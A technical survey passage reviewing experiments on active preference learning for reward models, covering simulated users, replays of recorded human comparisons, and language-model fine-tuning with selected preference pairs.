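Info-Synth, the method of Nadagouda and colleagues, assumes the confidence-aware model when it constructs a pair, so a simulated user who follows the same model would give it an advantage over methods that assume constant noise. Nadagouda and colleagues test Info-Synth on synthetic data, on text summaries and on the controller settings of a simulated robot. In some synthetic tests the method can choose any pair, and in others it has to choose from a fixed list. Comparing the two measures how much worse it does when limited to existing items. Although the robot is simulated, somebody still has to judge whether its path is too jittery or cuts corners too sharply.

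### Three styles defined by a sentence

Schacht and colleagues used the CLIP embedding of a sentence as the true θ for each of their formula users. One sentence was "An image with warm colors depicting bright sunshine", and the other two described medieval times and advanced technology. Each user's score for a prompt is therefore the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and that user's sentence. The runs of 10 to 110 episodes contain 60 to 660 answers.

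Schacht and colleagues measure two errors. The cosine error is 1 minus the cosine similarity between θ̂ and θ, so it is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The prediction error is the share of 5,000 new pairs for which θ̂ picks the wrong prompt. These pairs use only tokens from the quarter of the vocabulary that the program set aside for testing.

Neither error depends on the length of θ̂, which makes the heavy penalty of λ = 100 less harmful than it seems. When θ̂ is short, the model gives each of the four options a probability close to 25%, and the fitted vector is approximately

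θ̂ ≈ (1/λ) × the sum, over all answers, of (embedding chosen − average of the four embeddings shown)

A larger λ then shortens θ̂ but barely changes its direction. In effect, the program averages the differences between what the user picked and what it showed them.

Schacht and colleagues report that ED-PBRL needed fewer answers than random selection for the sunny style, with similar trends for the other two styles. They also show images from the run with the median cosine error after 660 answers, which is more representative than the best run. To make these images, the program added high-scoring test tokens to a plain prompt. The images from ED-PBRL had higher true scores than those from random selection.

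These conditions favour both methods. The formula user's choice depends on the embedding of the prompt and not on the image, so a badly drawn hand cannot affect it. Its θ is also the embedding of a sentence much like the prompts, while a person's taste may depend on things that CLIP represents poorly. And someone whose taste fits into one sentence could just add that sentence to the prompt.

Schacht and colleagues also do not specify whether the simulated user draws its answers from the multinomial logit probabilities or always picks the option with the highest score, so it is unclear how noisy the answers were. If one option scores 0.4 and the other three score 0.2, the model gives the best option a 29% chance, barely better than the 25% from guessing. A simulated user that draws from these probabilities would answer almost at random, while one that always picks the highest score would never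 make a mistake. Most people are probably somewhere in between.

### GPT-4.1-mini as the user

A language model that takes images as input avoids some of these problems. Schacht and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, a short description such as "Futuristic style with advanced technologies" and asked it to choose the best match among four images. Its choices can depend on details that the image generator added, and they need not follow the multinomial logit model. However, there is no true θ to compare with θ̂, so the test is how often θ̂ correctly predicts GPT-4.1-mini's choice in new queries. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

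For each of ten styles, they fitted θ to 50 episodes (300 answers) and tested it on 10 more episodes. They did this three times with different test episodes and averaged the results. The accuracies below are for λ = 100, one of four values they tried.

| Style | ED-PBRL | Random selection | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberpunk | 81.1% | 52.8% | +28.3 |
| Ancient | 71.7% | 48.9% | +22.8 |
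| Watercolour | 61.7% | 39.4% | +22.2 |
| Futuristic | 77.2% | 57.2% | +20.0 |
| Medieval | 66.7% | 50.6% | +16.1 |
| Sunny | 48.9% | 35.0% | +13.9 |
| Minimalist | 53.9% | 45.6% | +8.3 |
| Noir | 47.2% | 51.7% | −4.4 |
| Landscape | 51.1% | 61.7% | −10.6 |
| Forest | 45.0% | 67.8% | −22.8 |
| Average | 60.4% | 51.1% | +9.4 |

ED-PBRL did better in seven styles and worse in three. The average difference across the ten styles has a standard error of about 5.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −3 to 21. If neither method were better, a split at least this uneven would happen about a third of the time. The results favour ED-PBRL, but ten styles are too few to rule out chance.

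Some of the variation between styles is probably noise. Each accuracy comes from 180 choices, so the difference for one style would have a standard error of about 5 points if the choices were independent. But GPT-4.1-mini is shown the same four subjects throughout an episode, with one more token added each time, so an image chosen early is likely to be chosen again. If each episode counted as only one independent choice, the standard error would be about 13 points. Repeating the fit three times does little to reduce the noise, because any two of the training sets share 40 of their 50 episodes.

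The design may also have contributed to the loss on forests and landscapes, because the criterion in the paper's appendix leaves out the slot for the subject. Whether a picture looks like a forest depends heavily on its subject, probably more than whether it looks like a watercolour does. This is a guess, and another run with new queries might not show the same pattern.

### Different test queries for each method

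Schacht and colleagues collected 60 episodes for each combination of style and method, and took both the training and the test episodes from those 60. They therefore appear to have tested each method on queries it had generated, which makes the two accuracies hard to compare.

For example, suppose both methods have learned θ perfectly. In the first method's test, the four images score 3, 0, 0 and 0, so the multinomial logit model predicts that the user will pick the best one 87% of the time. In the second method's test, they score 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the predicted rate is 48%. The first method would look far more accurate even though the two estimates are identical. ED-PBRL looks for prompts with widely spread embeddings, so its test queries may have clearer winners. They could also be harder, if the images differ mainly in ways unrelated to the style.

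The same tokens may also appear in both training and test prompts, probably more often with ED-PBRL than with random selection. ED-PBRL's search adds at most one token to each slot of a policy in each of 100 iterations. If the four policies stay identical, each slot ends up with at most 100 tokens, compared with about 830 in the full vocabulary if every slot has the same number. If all 100 tokens were used equally often, about 87% of the tokens in ED-PBRL's test prompts would already have appeared in the 50 training episodes, compared with about 21% for random selection.

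Repetition is unlikely to explain the whole result. By the same calculation, only a third of ED-PBRL's test tokens would have appeared in 10 training episodes, yet Schacht and colleagues report an accuracy of about 60% at every training size from 10 to 50 episodes. Random selection did worse with less data, so the methods differed more at smaller training sizes than in the table. Perhaps 60 well-chosen answers are enough to learn these styles, or perhaps ED-PBRL's test queries were easy enough that the next 240 answers made no difference. Testing both estimates on the same queries would distinguish these explanations. The formula-user experiments are more convincing on this point because their test pairs come from a separate vocabulary, not from either method's questionnaire.

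GPT-4.1-mini is also an easier user than a person. It matches images to a fixed description, while a person may get bored, change their mind, or like a picture for its subject rather than its style. We also don't know how predictable its choices are. If it gave its most common answer to a repeated question only 65% of the time, no model could predict more than 65% of its choices, and an accuracy of 60% would be close to the best possible. If it always gave the same answer, there would be much more room for improvement.

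### Prompt variety and one participant

For the version of ED-PBRL that trains four language models with REINFORCE, Schacht and colleagues measured only the design criterion and how much the four models' prompts differed. They did not test this version on preferences. The average cosine similarity between prompts from different models was 0.140 after training, compared with 0.185 for the untrained models. In a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the prompts formed four clusters, one for each model.

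Similarity falls by 24%, but the information rises by less. If four embeddings of length 1 have an average similarity of c and each is equally likely to win, the trace of the Fisher information is ¾(1 − c), which rises by about 6%, from 0.611 to 0.645. This figure may understate the improvement, because the training criterion also rewards covering many directions, which the trace does not measure. Without answers from a user, simulated or human, we cannot tell how many queries the extra information would save.

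Schacht and colleagues also include a preliminary example with one person, who stated a preference for "foresty images with a lot of green, nature and landscapes". After the questionnaire, the participant chose four new base prompts, including "A novice boxer" and "Half open window", and the model from each method ranked personalized images for them. The scores shown with the images are each model's own predictions, and Schacht and colleagues don't report which set the participant preferred. The example therefore shows what personalized images look like but provides no evidence that ED-PBRL beats random selection. The participant's taste also combines the two styles in which ED-PBRL did worst with GPT-4.1-mini.

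### Tracking uncertainty in a neural reward model

ED-PBRL's experiments use fixed designs, so they don't test whether a program can choose better queries by learning from earlier answers. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) studies this with a neural network as the reward model. The program chooses pairs of short robot recordings from a pool.

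To choose queries by mutual information, the program needs a range of reward models that are all plausible given the answers so far. It then looks for a pair about which these models make confident but conflicting predictions. Keeping track of every plausible combination of weights is expensive. A network with 17 inputs and two layers of 64 units has 5,377 weights, so their covariance matrix would have about 29 million entries. Zhou and Biyik reduce this to 40,000 entries by letting the weights vary in only 200 directions. Their method, Preference EKF, has three steps:

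1. The program trains the network on eight answers and saves 200 snapshots of the weights during training. It uses the main directions in which the weights moved as the 200 directions.
2. It represents its uncertainty along these directions as a Gaussian distribution. After each new answer, an *extended Kalman filter* updates the mean and covariance. This algorithm, widely used in robotics, treats the Bradley–Terry formula as a straight line near the current estimate.
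3. It draws 100 reward models from the distribution, calculates the mutual information for the available pairs, and asks about the pair with the highest value.

The filter needs only the latest answer, so the program does not have to retrain on earlier ones. But the approximation assumes that the noise in an answer always has a variance of 0.07. The true variance, p(1 − p), falls that low only at p ≈ 0.92, so the filter gives too much weight to answers to near-ties. Zhou and Biyik found that performance was sensitive to the noise settings. When the assumed noise was too small, the model improved for a few queries and then got steadily worse.

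### When active selection helped

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour from simulated machines that run, twirl a pen or find their way through a maze. The simulated user compares two 50-step recordings by their total reward, which the task defines, and answers according to the Bradley–Terry model. About 5% to 15% of the answers favour the worse recording. After the eight initial answers, the program asks 60 queries from a pool of 150,000 pairs. The experiment then tests all methods on the same 3,000 pairs, which avoids the problem with ED-PBRL's test queries.

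The four baselines represent uncertainty in other ways. An ensemble trains five separate networks, and dropout switches off random parts of a single network. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the best weights. Last-layer MCMC draws many plausible values for the final layer only. The table shows how much active selection improved each method's score over random selection, averaged over 12 runs. The score is the normalized area under the curve of test log-likelihood, so both fast learning and good final predictions raise it.

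| Method | Gain from active selection | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Preference EKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| Laplace | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.03 | below 0.001 |

Active selection clearly helped the ensemble and also helped the Laplace and MCMC methods. It made little difference to Preference EKF, and Zhou and Biyik conclude that the active version was on par with the random one.

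Yet Preference EKF was more accurate than the ensemble. When both used active selection, its score was 0.05 higher. Active selection added 0.01 to its score, so even with random queries it was about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with active ones. In this experiment, a better reward model therefore improved accuracy more than better queries did. Preference EKF often started well ahead of the baselines after the eight initial answers, so part of its lead existed before any queries were selected. It kept its lead over the other methods when they all used only five sampled models.

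The rule for choosing queries also mattered. Zhou and Biyik tried asking about the pairs whose predicted answer was most uncertain, and the pairs on which the sampled models' predictions differed most. Neither rule improved on random selection for Preference EKF or last-layer MCMC, the two most accurate methods. This fits the earlier argument that an answer can be uncertain because of noise that further questions won't remove.

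Preference EKF had a larger advantage in computing time. Its active version took 12.1 minutes, compared with 780.2 minutes for last-layer MCMC, and the difference between their scores was not statistically significant (p = 0.064). When a user is waiting for the next query, speed could matter more than a small difference in accuracy.

Better predictions did not lead to visibly better behaviour, however. When Zhou and Biyik used the learned reward models to train controllers for the machines, all the active methods gave similar results, which were about as good as those from training on the true reward or slightly worse. A reward model can evidently make more mistakes about individual pairs and still be good enough for training.

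### Rewards learned from images

Zhou and Biyik also tried V-D4RL, which replaces the machines' numerical states with rendered images. The extended Kalman filter becomes slow when its inputs are large, and ten colour frames of 84 by 84 pixels contain 211,680 numbers. They therefore passed each frame through an image network that others had trained, then averaged the embeddings into one list of 512 numbers. The filter tracked uncertainty only in the layers that turn this list into a reward.

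Preference EKF performed about as well as the ensemble and better than dropout. The benefit of active selection varied across the three tasks, though Zhou and Biyik describe the overall improvement for Preference EKF as promising. The program received 150 answers before it chose its first query, more than twice the total of 68 in the main experiments, and active selection could not have reduced that initial number. The simulated user compared total rewards and had no preferences about how the images looked, so the experiment tests learning from pixels more than learning someone's visual taste.

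### From simulated answers to people's

A further test by Zhou and Biyik is the clearest warning about simulated users. They replaced the simulated answers with preference labels from crowd workers, over five runs of the 12 tasks. None of the methods predicted these labels well, and active selection did not beat random selection for any of them. Even the ensemble, which had gained the most with simulated users, lost its advantage.

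Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers had different preferences, which a model of a single person cannot represent. If so, we still don't know whether active selection helps when one person gives all the answers. But the workers may also have judged the recordings by something other than total reward, or made more mistakes on some pairs than the Bradley–Terry model predicts. A single person could do either, and the main simulation could not have revealed this because its user was built to follow the formula.

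## Replays of recorded human choices

Simulated users follow rules that people may not follow, but recruiting people for every run of every method is expensive. Researchers can instead replay comparisons that people have already answered. They hide the answers and let the program choose a pair, then reveal the answer for that pair, refit the model and repeat. This lets them test many methods on the same human choices.

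### A limited pool with fixed answers

In a replay, the program can only choose pairs that already have a recorded answer. A replay therefore cannot test query synthesis, since a newly composed prompt has no recorded answer. The fixed pool of recorded pairs also limits how much the data collected by two methods can differ. Once each method has used 80% of the pool, they share at least three quarters of their answers, and once both have used the whole pool, their data are identical.

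Most datasets record only one answer per pair. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, but the one person who compared them picked B. The theorems about fixed lists assume that asking repeatedly would eventually show that people prefer A. In a replay, asking again returns B every time, so it makes sense to use each pair only once. This rules out any algorithm that repeats questions to settle close comparisons.

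Since nobody knows the true θ, researchers usually measure how often the model correctly predicts recorded answers that they left out of the fit. Those answers contain noise too, so the best achievable accuracy is unknown. The test pairs also tend to come from the same source as the pool, so rare cases have little effect on measured accuracy. A program that finds the one unusual prompt among 10,000, as in Das and colleagues' example, would raise accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

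### Comparisons of chatbot answers

Zhao and Jun replayed Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, which contains human choices between chatbot answers. They took embeddings from Gemma 2, a small language model, and trained only the weights of a linear score. The program chose pairs in batches of 50. They averaged the results over 50 runs, each with a different random split into training and test pairs.

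They compared their greedy rule, which selects by confidence width minus estimated margin, with five baselines:

- Random selection.
- Uncertainty sampling, which picks the pair with the smallest predicted gap in scores.
- Selective sampling, which goes through the pairs in random order and takes the first one whose confidence interval starts below 0.1.
- APO, which picks the pair with the widest confidence interval.
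- D-optimal design, which picks the pair that most increases the determinant of the Fisher information.

The greedy rule was consistently more accurate than all five on the test pairs. D-optimal design did well early but improved little near the end, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and finished close to the greedy rule. This makes sense because the estimated gaps are unreliable at first, so it is better to cover many directions. Later, most directions are estimated well enough that asking about pairs with small gaps helps. The greedy rule accounts for both how well a direction is covered and how small the gap is.

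Zhao and Jun say D-optimal design stalls late because it does not use the answers. However, their formula includes the current estimate of θ, which depends on the answers, so it is unclear which version they ran. Selective sampling has a different problem, because they write each pair as the chosen answer minus the rejected one, and a negative predicted gap therefore means the model predicted the recorded answer incorrectly. The rule can use this to pick pairs the model gets wrong, which would be impossible with a person who had not answered yet. Since all 50 runs use the same recorded answers, the variation between runs does not show how much the results would change with other people.

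A second test used the fitted scores to choose new chatbot answers. For each of 1,000 prompts outside the pool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote eight answers and the model picked the one with the highest score. Two larger reward models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, then judged the picks. Zhao and Jun report the relative improvement

100 × (greedy rule − baseline) / (baseline − random answer)

where each term is an average judge score. If a random answer scores 10, the baseline's picks 12 and the greedy rule's picks 12.2, the improvement is 10%. If the baseline's picks scored only 10.4 and the greedy rule's 10.6, the same difference of 0.2 would be a 50% improvement, so large percentages can reflect a weak baseline.

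The results favoured the greedy rule over every baseline, with both judges and at all three numbers of training answers. The gains were largest over selective sampling and smaller over D-optimal design, and some confidence intervals included zero. This test extends the replay to answers nobody had compared, but because the judges are models, it does not show that people would prefer the greedy rule's picks.

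Zhao and Jun tested their round-based algorithm only on synthetic answers. Of the 100 pairs, 60 had large gaps, and the other 40 had small gaps and nearly the same direction. The longest runs used 20,000 answers, an average of 200 per pair, which a dataset with one answer per pair could not provide. The algorithm did better than all five baselines. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the rest because it kept asking about the 40 small-gap pairs and learned little about other directions.

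The theorems do not cover the tested version of the algorithm. It starts with 75 warm-up answers, far fewer than the theory requires, and skips the final round of repeated questions. The score also favours the method. It counts the pairs whose estimated gap is larger than its uncertainty, which is what the algorithm is designed to achieve, and does not check whether the predicted preference is correct.

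### Putting images and texts in order

Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues (2024), in *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample*, try to rank a whole list of items from as few comparisons as possible. Their measure is the ordering error, the share of pairs that the fitted scores put in the wrong order. They prove that for n items, d weights and T answers, the probability of an ordering error of ε or more is at most about

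(4dT / εn) × (α + β), with α = exp(−Δ² / (8dCM²))

Here M is the largest value over all pairs of

p(1 − p) √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

where H is the Fisher information from the answers so far. Δ measures how far the choice probabilities are from 50%, relative to how far apart the items are in the ranking, and C depends on the lengths of θ and the embeddings. The term β has a similar form without the factor p(1 − p), and usually matters less. As answers accumulate, M shrinks and the bound falls exponentially.

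The square root in M is the standard error of the gap in scores, which APO uses. Multiplying it by p(1 − p) gives approximately the standard error of the predicted choice probability. For example, suppose the gap has a standard error of 1 for each of two pairs, but the predicted probability is 50% for the first and 95% for the second. The standard error of the probability is then 0.25 for the first pair and about 0.05 for the second. GURO, the selection rule of Bergström and colleagues, chooses the pair with the largest standard error of the probability, so it selects the first, while APO ranks the two equally. Like the greedy rule of Zhao and Jun, GURO favors pairs that have predicted probabilities near 50% and differ in directions about which there is little information.

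The bound is too loose to predict how many answers a ranking needs. For the longest list tested, which had 6,072 images, it would require every predicted probability to have a standard error below one in a million. Its main use is to suggest the selection rule, and the evidence that the rule works comes from replays of three datasets.

| Dataset | What people judged | Items | Recorded comparisons | Share of possible pairs, at most |
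|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageClarity | How distorted versions of one image were | 100 | 27,730 | 100% |
| WiscAds | Which political advertisement was more negative | 935 | 9,528 | 2.2% |
| IMDB-WIKI-SbS | Which of two people looked older | 6,072 | 110,349 | 0.6% |

ImageClarity has 5.6 answers per possible pair on average. When a pair had several answers, the replay revealed one at random and removed it from the pool, so asking again could produce a different answer. None of the three datasets records what people like, though judging a text's negativity is somewhat subjective.

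On ImageClarity, the choice of selection rule made only a modest difference. On the other two datasets, the clearest differences were between types of model. Models that scored items only by their embeddings improved quickly and then levelled off. TrueSkill, which gives each item its own score and ignores embeddings, improved more slowly but kept improving. Bergström and colleagues combined the two in a hybrid model:

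s(x) = θ·φ(x) + ζₓ

where ζₓ is a correction for item x alone. It learned as quickly as the embedding models without levelling off. Even when the embeddings came from an untrained network and were useless, the hybrid model did about as well as TrueSkill.

The embedding still helps with items nobody has compared. In one replay, the program first ranked 3,000 of the IMDB-WIKI-SbS images using 10,000 comparisons. When the researchers then added the other 3,072 images, the error rose sharply for TrueSkill, moderately for the hybrid model and only slightly for the embedding models.

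GURO was never worse than the other selection rules in these replays, but it was sometimes only about as good. A separate simulation with X-ray images compared GURO with a version that leaves out p(1 − p), which makes it equivalent to APO's rule adapted to ranking. That version appeared to do worse than random selection.

Bergström and colleagues point out that their replays draw on a limited amount of recorded data, so different algorithms select unusually similar comparisons. This could hide an advantage that GURO would have with people answering live, and they recommend testing it that way.

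They also found that a replay can favour the wrong method when researchers treat a ranking fitted to the recorded answers as the truth. In one replay of 1,000 ImageClarity comparisons, TrueSkill seemed to overtake GURO after about 350 answers when they measured each method's distance to a ranking fitted to the same 1,000 comparisons. When they used a ranking fitted to all 27,730 comparisons instead, GURO came closer. TrueSkill was fitting noise in the small sample, and the ranking fitted to that sample contained the same noise.

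### Sharing answers between users

Another way to ask a person fewer questions is to learn from other people's answers. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) models each user as a mixture of a few *prototypes*, or typical sets of preferences. The program learns the prototypes from everyone's answers, so for a new user it learns only the weight of each prototype. With two prototypes, this takes a single number, whereas a separate preference vector on CLIP embeddings takes 768.

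In a test with text summaries, PAL correctly predicted 91.6% of new users' choices after each user had answered 10 questions. After 20 answers, it predicted new users' choices about as accurately as those of users in the training data. The best of three language models trained with versions of DPO correctly predicted 55.4% of new users' choices. These models do not adapt to a new user's answers, so the comparison does not show that PAL learns more from the same 10 answers.

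These users are also artificial. Chen and colleagues used a version of the dataset in which one group always prefers longer summaries and the other always prefers shorter ones, so a single well-chosen question would reveal which group a new user belongs to. The result shows that PAL can find a simple shared pattern, but not that 10 answers are enough to learn a real person's taste.

For images, Chen and colleagues used real choices from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of comparisons between generated pictures. PAL predicted 70.0% of the choices in test data that did not overlap with the training data, compared with 68.0% for PickScore, a much larger model trained on the same data. On test data that did overlap, PAL's accuracy was 79.3% and PickScore's was 74.2%. Overlap can therefore inflate a model's accuracy in a replay by 6 to 9 points.

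PAL's improvement over PickScore is not evidence that personalization helps, because PAL also beat the previous best result when it used a single prototype for everyone. Chen and colleagues suggest that strict instructions may have made people's choices too uniform. They added personal differences by tinting some of the pictures, so that one group preferred red tones and the other blue. With the most tinted pictures, PAL reached 95.2%, while a single model for all users reached 75.4%. The Pick-a-Pic tests cover only users from the training data, so they do not show how many answers a new user would need.

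In theory, the error from having only m answers from a new user scales as √(K/m), where K is the number of prototypes. The prototypes also have an error, which scales as D/√N when K is small, where D is the length of the embedding and N is the number of earlier users. CLIP embeddings have 768 numbers, so making this second error small would take well over 590,000 earlier users, ignoring constants. PAL reduces the number of questions for each new user by relying on many earlier answers, and it cannot represent someone whose taste is not a mixture of the prototypes.

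Chen and colleagues do not choose the questions actively, but their method could be combined with active selection. The most useful questions for a new user would be those for which the prototypes predict different answers.

### Whether one score can describe people's choices

All these models assume that a score plus logistic noise determines each choice. An accuracy of 70% on recorded choices is not enough to test this assumption, because the model could be exactly right about people who choose inconsistently or wrong about people who choose consistently. Distinguishing these cases requires several answers to the same pair.

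The replays by Bergström and colleagues provide a better test. The hybrid model, which gives each image its own correction, kept improving after the embedding models leveled off. These corrections would not have helped if noise alone had caused the leveling off, so a linear score on those embeddings must have missed something that consistently affected people's judgments. A better embedding might capture it.

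Some preferences do not fit any set of scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because different qualities stand out in each comparison. Cycles can also arise from combining the answers of people who are each consistent. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example with three people, in which two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This happens, for example, if their rankings are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B.

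Suppose two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. In the Bradley–Terry model, each of these majorities means a score gap of log 2, or 0.69. The three gaps would add up to 2.08, but the gaps around any loop must add up to zero. If a program selects all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all the items the same score. If it selects only the pairs A–B and B–C, the fitted model predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when the true figure is 33%.

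When a program combines several people's answers, the answers may not fit the formula even if those people agree on every score. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the gap between scores by a number for how consistently each person chooses. Suppose this number is 2 for half the people and 0.5 for the rest. At a gap of 1, 75% of all answers favour the better item, so the fitted gap is 1.11. At a gap of 3, 91% do, and the fitted gap is 2.28 instead of the 3.32 expected from the first result. A program that asks mainly about large gaps will therefore underestimate how consistently people choose between similar items, although it will still rank the items correctly.

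Collecting more comparisons does not always reveal such differences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise answers alone cannot identify the types of people who gave them, and that rankings of at least three items are needed. For example, if each person answers only once, a 50% split could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two equal groups have opposite tastes. Datasets that link several answers to the same user, like the ones PAL uses, make it easier to distinguish these cases.

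A stricter test of whether one score per item is enough uses choice probabilities. If people prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, a model with one score per item and the same kind of noise for every pair implies that they prefer A to C at least 70% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of this rule in every combination of language model and dataset it tested. This is a reason for caution in using language models as simulated users, but it does not show how often people break the rule.

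### How a wrong model misleads active selection

If the model is correct, choosing different pairs changes only how precisely we learn θ. If it is wrong, the choice of pairs also affects which θ the program learns. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that when comparisons come from many people, the fitted score depends partly on how the pairs were sampled. With random selection, the model at least fits the typical pairs in the pool. Active selection favors unusual pairs, so the model can fit those well and the typical ones badly.

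For example, suppose 100 pictures are described only by their warmth. For 99 of them, warmth runs evenly from 0 to 0.4, and the person's score is five times the warmth. The last picture has a warmth of 1, which the person finds garish and scores −1. Under a rule that picks the pairs with the largest difference in warmth, the first 99 questions would compare the garish picture with each of the others. The person would usually reject it, so the program would infer that they dislike warmth.

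That conclusion predicts the preferred picture in only the 99 pairs that include the garish one, or 2% of all 4,950 pairs. Among 99 random questions, about two would include the garish picture, so the program would most likely conclude that the person likes warmth and get the other 98% of pairs right. Testing the model on a few random pairs would reveal the mistake. Replays with random test pairs include this check, but a live questionnaire made up only of active queries does not.

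The replays of Bergström and colleagues show signs of this problem. BALD, which selects pairs by mutual information, levelled off at a higher error than random selection when the model used only embeddings. The difference was less noticeable with the hybrid model, as we would expect if model errors had led BALD to select poor pairs. But BALD also levelled off in the X-ray simulation, where the model was correct. Bergström and colleagues suggest that BALD avoids pairs with noisy answers, even though a ranking needs those pairs to separate similar items. A wrong model is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

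Errors in the answers can cause the same kind of problem. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) considers language models that label pairs in place of people. A judge's errors may balance out over the usual mix of pairs but may stop balancing out when active selection changes that mix. The same could happen with people who, for instance, favour longer answers when they are in a hurry.

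*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues instead that departures from the Bradley–Terry model harm random selection more than designed queries. It claims that any departure, however small, raises the number of random comparisons needed for n items from the order of n log n to the order of n²/γ², where γ is the size of the departure. Designed queries can avoid this increase if γ is known. For 500 items and γ = 0.08, n²/γ² is about 39 million.

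This is weak evidence for active selection in practice. By the same formula, a smaller departure requires more comparisons, which would make sense for measuring the departure but not for predicting choices well. Heckel and colleagues' results also show that random selection can rank items by win rate with on the order of n log n comparisons, without assuming the Bradley–Terry model.

Another approach is to define a goal that still makes sense when the model is wrong. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) estimates the choice probability for every pair, then finds the scores whose gaps come closest to those probabilities, giving each pair equal weight. In the example with three people, all items get the same score, even if the program asked about one pair far more often than the others. This works for ranking a few language models, but a trillion possible prompts form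 too many pairs to estimate.

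## Language-model training runs scored by other models

Developers who collect preferences usually want a language model that writes better answers, and predicting people's choices is only a step towards that. Some researchers therefore test selection rules by training a language model on the selected pairs:

1. One or more language models write several answers to each prompt, and a selection rule picks pairs of answers to label.
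2. A reward model or a large language model labels the pairs in place of a person.
3. The researchers fine-tune a language model on the labelled pairs, usually with DPO.
4. A reward model or an AI judge scores the fine-tuned model's answers.

They then repeat the process with randomly selected pairs and compare the two fine-tuned models.

### Why reward-model accuracy is not enough

Preference labels from a more accurate model do not always produce a better language model. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared a reward model with a large language model acting as a judge, using each to label pairs. The reward model scored 0.839 on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models recognize better answers, and the judge scored 0.744. But in early experiments, the reward model's labels produced significantly worse fine-tuned models, so the team used the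 judge.

However, the result of a training run depends on the starting model, the training algorithm, and the algorithm's settings, so a selection rule can look good because it suits one algorithm. Training is expensive, so researchers typically repeat each run only three to five times, whereas Zhao and Jun could average their replays over 50 runs.

If the same model labels the pairs and scores the results, a high score shows that training copied that model's preferences, including its mistakes. For example, if the labeller tends to pick longer answers, the fine-tuned model will learn to write longer ones and its score will rise, even if people would have preferred the short ones.

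### Choosing pairs by their gradients

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, adapt the selection rule of APO to a whole language model. APO measures uncertainty from the difference between two embeddings, but DPO has no fixed embedding, so Lin and colleagues use gradients instead. The gradient g(x, y) lists how much the model's implied reward for answer y to prompt x would change if each weight in the network changed slightly. Their rule picks the pair with the largest value of

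√(dᵀV⁻¹d), where d = g(x, y₁) − g(x, y₂)

Here V is the sum of ddᵀ over the pairs already selected, plus a constant multiple of the identity matrix. The rule favours pairs whose two answers would change the network in ways that earlier pairs have not covered. If the reward were linear in the embedding, its gradient would be the embedding itself, and the rule would be the simplified version of APO that ignores predicted probabilities.

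Lin and colleagues prove that, for a very wide network of a simple type, this quantity limits the error in the estimated gap between two rewards. Their proof does not cover transformers, the networks used in language models, which they leave to future work.

For a model with 7 billion weights, V would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, making the calculation impossible without shortcuts. Lin and colleagues first reduce the gradient to 1% or 2% of its full length by using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. They then multiply the gradient by a random matrix that shrinks it to 8,192 numbers, which leaves V with only 67 million entries. Such *random projections* approximately preserve the inner products between gradients. Results were worse with fewer than 8,192 numbers and did not improve with more.

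To save time, the program selects 50 pairs before it retrains the model and recalculates the gradients. It still updates V after each selection, so a near-duplicate of a pair it has just picked gets a low value, unlike in the batch method of Shen and colleagues. The program also scales every gradient to length 1, because longer answers tend to have smaller gradients and the rule would otherwise favour short answers.

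Lin and colleagues used the datasets TLDR, which contains summaries of Reddit posts, and WebGPT, which contains long answers to questions. In each round, Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B or Qwen3-4B generated three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the program selected 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs. Nobody had compared these new answers, so a reward model trained on human choices labelled them. The same reward model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers to 100 prompts.

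ActiveDPO earned higher average rewards than random selection, APO and a rule that Muldrew and colleagues proposed in 2024. Lin and colleagues plot these gains as curves but do not report how many labels ActiveDPO saved. ActiveDPO's win rate against the starting model was generally ahead of the other methods' only in the last few rounds. In one comparison of average rewards, all the methods finished close together, which Lin and colleagues explain by saying that selection tends to matter less for larger models. The comparison with APO does not isolate the effect of selection, because their version of APO kept the original answers while the other methods used new ones in each round.

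A separate experiment suggests that the best pairs depend on the model. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different data, then trained each copy on three sets of preference pairs. The set that gave one copy its highest win rate gave the other its lowest. Each combination was run only once, so some of this difference may be chance. If it is real, a company could not expect one well-chosen set of pairs to be the best for every later model.

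### Choosing pairs with a large gap in quality

ActiveUltraFeedback starts with a much more varied pool. For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, write one answer each, which makes 435 possible pairs. The program predicts a score for every answer, selects one pair per prompt and obtains a label for it. It updates its predictions after every 64 prompts.

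Melikidze and colleagues measure uncertainty by putting 20 small networks on top of an existing reward model, whose weights stay fixed. The average of the 20 scores is the prediction, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty. The networks could become identical because they all learn from the same labels, so a penalty keeps each one close to its own random starting weights. The upper and lower bounds on a score are one or two standard deviations from the average.

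The two new selection rules both look for a large gap:

- *Double reversed Thompson sampling* (DRTS) draws a random score for every answer from between its bounds and picks the answer with the highest. It then draws new scores and picks the answer with the lowest.
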